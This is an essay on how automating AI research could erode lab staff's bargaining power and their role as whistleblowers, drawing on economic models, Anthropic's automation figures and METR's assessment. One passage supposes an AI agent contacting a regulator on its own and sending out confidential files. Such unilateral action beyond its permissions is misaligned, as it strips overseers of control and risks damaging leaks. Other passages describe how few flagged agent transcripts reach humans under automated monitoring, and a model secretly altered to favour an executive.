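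In that sense legal rights work better for people who already have leverage, though they also help people who have none. A lab can replace a safety tester fairly easily, but under SB 53 it still has to prove that it didn't dismiss her for reporting a danger, and it may have to pay her legal fees if it fails. A credible chance of compensation should make her more willing to report, much as higher unemployment benefits did for ordinary workers.

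Legislation also avoids the problem that researchers who bargain alone tend to ask for money rather than the freedom to speak about risk. A statute removes gag clauses for everyone it covers, including staff who never noticed them, and no lab has to worry that it will be the only one whose staff can talk.

Staff still need bargaining power where the law does not protect them. In California, the law does not cover most criticism of a lab, most contact with journalists and outside assessors, or warnings about dangers that are several years away. Staff also need bargaining power when they look for their next job. California's general law forbids an employer to punish an employee for a report she made at a previous company, but this protects her only once she is hired. If a rival lab rejects her because it fears what she might report next, she will probably never be able to prove it.

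## What happens to staff leverage if AI does the research

Where the law does not protect them, lab staff depend on being hard to replace. The labs are pursuing research automation, meaning AI systems doing the work that human AI researchers and engineers now do, which would weaken that protection. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from Anthropic's share prospectus that the company's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise.

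Some people expect staff to lose their leverage if AI does the research, while some economic research suggests that a few of them could first gain more. Sceptics doubt that safety staff ever had much. A separate worry is that too few people would remain inside the labs to notice when something goes wrong.

### Researchers who become replaceable

AI can weaken a researcher's threat to resign long before it matches her abilities. If it lets four people do the work of five, a lab can lose one of the five without hiring a replacement. The researchers who told Axios that their expertise may not command a premium for long seem to expect something like this. Some outsiders think staff will keep their leverage for only about a year, partly because newly listed labs will have to answer to shareholders.

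*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2024) gives an economic reason to take this forecast seriously. It argues that automation targets the tasks with the highest "rents" (the part of a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere), so the workers who do those tasks lose that premium as well as some of their work.

This description doesn't fit lab researchers neatly. If a rival would pay a researcher just as much, her salary contains no rent in this sense. But the rival's offer depends on the same scarcity of researchers, and the rival is automating research too. Once all the labs need fewer people like her, her best alternative may be a job outside frontier AI at a fraction of the pay.

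### Fewer people to notice

Even staff who never bargain over anything can witness what their lab does. A lab that replaced most of its staff with AI would have fewer witnesses, even if its managers only wanted to save money or move faster.

Suppose 200 people at a lab know that it skipped a safety test, and each has a 1% chance of telling an outsider. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If only 20 people know, the chance is 18%, and if five know, it is 5%. So if AI did the research and fewer people knew about such lapses, the public would hear much less, even if contracts stayed the same and the remaining staff were just as willing to speak.

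People in a small team do not really decide independently whether to speak up. Each might feel more responsible for doing so, since nobody else is likely to. But the lab could also identify more easily who had spoken, and an executive can persuade, pay off or frighten five people more easily than 200. Today, an executive who wanted a model to secretly favour him would have to get the change past many colleagues, but he might need the help of very few if AI systems wrote, tested and approved most changes.

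### Why the last human tasks become more valuable

Automation could also make some researchers harder to replace for a while. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others. The title refers to the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, an example the economist Michael Kremer used in 1993 to illustrate production in which one bad part ruins the whole.

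The essay by aleximas, *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the model step by step. A worker divides *h* hours equally among *m* tasks, and the quality of each task is her productivity, *a*, times the hours she gives it. Output is all the qualities multiplied together. If machines take over *k* of the tasks and do each at quality *q*, she has more time for the rest, and output becomes

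*q*ᵏ × (*a* × *h* / (*m* − *k*))ᵐ⁻ᵏ

A hypothetical researcher spends ten hours a week on each of four tasks: choosing experiments, writing code, running the experiments and judging the results. If ten hours' work on a task has a quality of 1, and her output is the product of the four qualities, her output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If AI does the coding and the running as well as she did, she can spend 20 hours on each of the other two tasks. Their quality doubles, and output rises to 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. Even if the AI's quality is only 0.6 on each of its tasks, output still rises to 0.6 × 0.6 × 2 × 2 = 1.44. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism, and it is why pay can rise when AI takes over part of a job.

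Now suppose AI also chooses the experiments, and she spends all 40 hours judging results, at a quality of 4. The table compares the lab's output with and without her as the AI improves, excluding her salary and the cost of running the AI.

| Quality of the AI at each task | Output if she judges the results | Output if AI does everything | What she adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
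| 3 | 108 | 81 | 27 |
| 4 | 256 | 256 | 0 |

Her contribution grows ninefold and then disappears, although the AI improves by the same amount each time. A commenter on aleximas's essay made the same point about white-collar workers, who may become more and more valuable "until suddenly, you're not." Employers also gain the most from automating the last task in a job, because only then can they stop paying the wage. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may automate several tasks at once even when the technology improves smoothly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) reaches a similar result from the order in which workers do their tasks.

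The model probably fits some lab work better than other work. A mistake in a large training run can waste a lot of computing time, so someone who reliably prevents such mistakes is very valuable. Mistakes matter less in early research, because a lab can try a hundred mediocre ideas and keep the one that works. If AI makes trying ideas easy enough, the lab may not need anyone with unusually good judgement to choose among them beforehand.

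### Whether safety staff had leverage to lose

The sceptics think labs fund safety research mainly to keep their star model builders happy. If they are right, safety staff have had little leverage of their own, and automating their work would change little while those builders still cared about safety. The main change would come when AI replaced the builders. The sceptics add that by then AI systems might be making the important decisions anyway.

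OpenAI's treatment of its superalignment team, and of the three safety researchers it dismissed, gives this view some support. In the earlier example, losing six safety researchers over a gag clause cost the lab $12 million. A lab that valued silence at $100 million would keep the clause at that cost, and would still keep it if automation halved the cost to $6 million.

But some safety researchers are stars, and others have colleagues who would leave with them. Safety staff can also embarrass a lab without threatening to leave, as the dismissals at OpenAI showed. The sceptics are more persuasive about what safety staff can win in private negotiation than about their influence in general.

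### The gag condition after automation

The earlier condition for dropping a gag clause was *n* × *f* × *r* > *b*, and the left-hand side came to $60 million a year for a lab with 300 researchers. The replacement and bottleneck forecasts change that figure in opposite directions.

If AI simply replaces researchers, the lab might need only 100 of them and lose $2 million when one leaves. The clause would then cost 100 × 2% × $2 million = $4 million a year, which is low enough that even a lab with little to hide might keep it.

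If a few people become bottlenecks, the lab might need only 50 people, but losing one could cost $100 million. The clause would then cost 50 × 2% × $100 million = $100 million a year, more than it did before any automation.

This would do little to help most staff. The lab would no longer compete for the other 250 researchers, and any who stayed in other roles would have no more leverage than people at an ordinary company. Even among the 50, the whole $100 million comes from one person (2% of 50), and the lab could privately release her from the clause while keeping it for everyone else.

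With so few people, *f* also becomes unpredictable. If none of the 50 objects, the clause costs nothing, and if two do, it costs $200 million. The people who remain may object more than their former colleagues did, because they see how much depends on them. They may also object less, because a lab choosing 50 people to trust with its most important work will probably prefer those who have never caused trouble. And if rivals are cutting researchers too, someone who would once have left over a clause may have no other lab to join.

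Automation also gives the lab more to hide. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish defended Anthropic's decision to withhold details of how AI was speeding up its work. He wrote that publishing them would be commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. The second reason is a reasonable safety argument. But if *b* rises from $100 million to $200 million for such reasons, the lab would keep the clause even in the bottleneck case.

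### How much of the research AI does now

Most of the public evidence concerns Anthropic, which described a prototype "R&D Automation Index" in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. The two levels that matter most at present are AL3 and AL4. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that at AL3, AI does large pieces of the work under close human direction, and at AL4, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

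In August 2026, Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. It rated more than 90% at AL3 or above, and none at AL5.

The figures are Anthropic's own, built from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks. The index also does not measure how much leverage staff have lost. The 26% might be the most routine work, in which case the people doing the rest could be as hard to replace as ever.

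METR, the nonprofit evaluator, provided an outside check in November, based on 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with great uncertainty. On those central figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level, but the range is wide enough that AI may well have doubled the pace or fallen far short of doubling it.

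Researchers told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant. According to McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. This evidence supports the bottleneck forecast for now, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for its work, but that AI companies give it access and free use of their models, and that its team had some disagreements about the findings. METR also warned that its index may exaggerate the improvement because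 it covers tasks that are easy to check.

The published estimates have risen quickly. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's documentation for its Opus 5.5 model, about six weeks earlier, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The documentation for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Someone who had seen only the public models would have had much weaker evidence of any acceleration, so outsiders depend heavily on what staff and evaluators are allowed to tell them about it.

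Faster progress also makes a former employee's knowledge go out of date sooner. If models improve twice as fast, six months of garden leave puts Ana as far behind as a year would have before.

OpenAI has said it is making strong progress towards its own target of an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, so its figures may not apply to OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

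### More code than progress

Anthropic told investors that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. In informal polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence, staff using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Despite these increases in code and self-rated productivity, progress was only about twice as fast.

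Amdahl's law explains how this can happen. Suppose half the work of improving a model goes 12 times faster and the other half goes no faster. The whole job takes 50% ÷ 12 + 50%, or about 54% of the time it used to, so progress is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did the first half instantly, progress could only be twice as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code.

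A slow step gives staff leverage only if it needs people who are hard to find. Many engineers can review code, and a lab can train AI to do more of it. If the slow step is waiting for chips, no employee gains leverage. METR saw no evidence of serious bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion. If it is right, any leverage staff get from being a bottleneck may not last long.

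### Headcount and pay

Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The number comes from the company's registration statement, which deserves more trust than a blog post because a company can face legal liability for false statements in it. This growth suggests that AI is not yet replacing researchers on a large scale, since one would then expect the most automated lab to be shrinking or at least hiring slowly.

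The economics in the essay by aleximas can explain this. When workers become more productive, their employer needs more of them if cheaper output brings in enough new business, and fewer otherwise. Demand for Anthropic's models has grown a great deal. Its revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, so it could afford to hire even as each engineer produced more.

Total headcount also includes salespeople and lawyers. But Zeki Data's estimates for research and engineering staff suggest that researchers were part of the expansion.

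Pay has not collapsed either. In June 2026, Anthropic had $23.7 billion of share-award costs still to record in its accounts, mostly over the next two years or so. That is roughly $4.5 million for each person it employed in September. The figure is an accounting cost, not a promise of cash, and it doesn't show how evenly the company spreads the awards.

Labs are also competing for people who can automate research. Axios cites a report that Lilian Weng, a cofounder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, was returning to OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve later AI. She was the fourth Thinking Machines cofounder to leave within a year. People who do this work may have unusual leverage while they build systems that reduce the leverage of other staff.

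None of this disproves the forecast that leverage will run out. On the O-ring account, hiring and pay would look healthy until shortly before they fell. A lab's hiring plans could change almost as quickly as AI has improved at reproducing published research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI systems have to reproduce the results of papers from their data and code. The systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and got nearly everything right 15 months later.

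### More overseers, human or artificial

Labs might hire more people to supervise AI than they lose in research, because each extra supervisor becomes more productive when one person can direct many AI systems, and because governments could require a minimum of human involvement. More supervisors would also mean more people who see the lab's work and might know a good deal about what could go wrong.

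Anthropic's figures are less encouraging. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time, nearly six for every employee. One automated monitor checks the agents' actions, and a second reviews them afterward. The second flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, but only about 50 reach a person. No company could have people read everything that so many agents do, and Anthropic at least publishes the numbers. Still, the staff who see those 50 transcripts learn only about the problems that the automated system rated most urgent.

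The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code* describes one of Anthropic's scenarios, in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. A company like that might treat its staff very well, but if a tenth of them worked on a model, only ten people would know how it was made.

AI systems could partly replace the employees who would otherwise have witnessed problems. A lab could give an AI auditor access to every test result and message, and have it report directly to a regulator. The auditor would not get tired or depend on a salary, and it could read far more than any employee. An outside body would have to control it, because a lab that controls its own auditor can change its instructions, limit what it sees or switch it off.

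AI systems also cannot take over the bargaining role of the staff they replace. An AI system cannot accept a rival's offer, which Hirschman would call exit, and the lab can run another copy at once. It can object, which he would call voice, only if the lab allows it, and the lab could retrain it if it kept objecting to a clause or a release.

If an AI agent contacted a regulator on its own initiative, the lab would have good reason to treat this as a malfunction. Anthropic's prospectus warns that its models may take harmful actions nobody told them to, and an AI that sends out confidential files whenever it suspects wrongdoing could do serious damage by mistake. The whistleblower protections in SB 53 and similar laws cover people, so they would not stop a lab from switching off such a system.

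### Signs that leverage is falling

Staff, candidates and outside analysts could look for changes in how labs treat people who might leave.

| Sign | What it could mean | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pay rises for a few stars and stalls for everyone else | Only a few people are still hard to replace | Rivals are bidding for famous names |
| The lab replaces leavers within weeks, or not at all | AI or the remaining staff can cover the work | A reorganisation, or more good applicants |
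| New contracts restrict speech more than old ones | The lab no longer fears that candidates will refuse | Lawyers are reacting to a recent leak |
| Fewer staff may use the strongest internal models | Important work needs fewer people, so there are also fewer witnesses | Tighter security after an attempted theft |

The pay gap could help distinguish between the forecasts. If AI were replacing researchers generally, pay for new hires should fall at most levels. If a few people were becoming bottlenecks, the gap between their pay and everyone else's should widen first. A lab's refusal to match a rival's offer would be less informative, since Anthropic refused to match Meta's offers in 2025 and still kept its staff.

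Who has access to the strongest models may matter most for whether anyone can report a danger, and it will be the hardest thing for outsiders to see. A lab could publish the number of people with access without revealing anything about the models. Candidates could also ask for the lab's current contract and compare it with one a friend signed two years earlier.

### Which concessions would last

Researchers who expect to lose their leverage have reason to use it now, but some of what they win could disappear along with it.

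A lab that has released a former employee in writing from a non-disparagement clause would struggle to bind her again without her consent. Current staff are less secure, because the lab can add a new clause to the paperwork for their next share grant, and an employee who doubts that she could find another job will probably sign. New recruits get whatever terms the lab offers when they join.

Company policies are easier to undo. In 2026, Anthropic replaced one version of its Responsible Scaling Policy after six weeks. A promise in such a policy not to silence safety concerns is valuable mainly while breaking it would hurt the company, for example by driving away staff or customers or damaging its reputation.

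Voting rights might give staff leverage for longer, because employees can vote even if they are easy to replace. Anthropic's employees other than its founders hold a special class of shares, Class E, with votes on a narrow set of issues, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. By Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that can choose a majority of the board. But the founders' own special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so staff can do little against them. If the company that holds the founders' share has fewer than three founders in it for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the employees' special shares are cancelled without payment.

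A statute is the hardest of these for a lab to undo, because the lab would need lawmakers' help. But the FRONTIER Act could replace the state laws that now protect lab staff, and even a law that stays in force may come to cover fewer people. SB 53's special protection covers only staff whose jobs involve assessing or managing safety risks, and if AI takes over most of the testing, few people will have such jobs. Lawmakers could fix this by protecting everyone who works at a lab, including contractors, whatever their job. Researchers who want to protect their successors could press their employers to support that change while those employers still need researchers.
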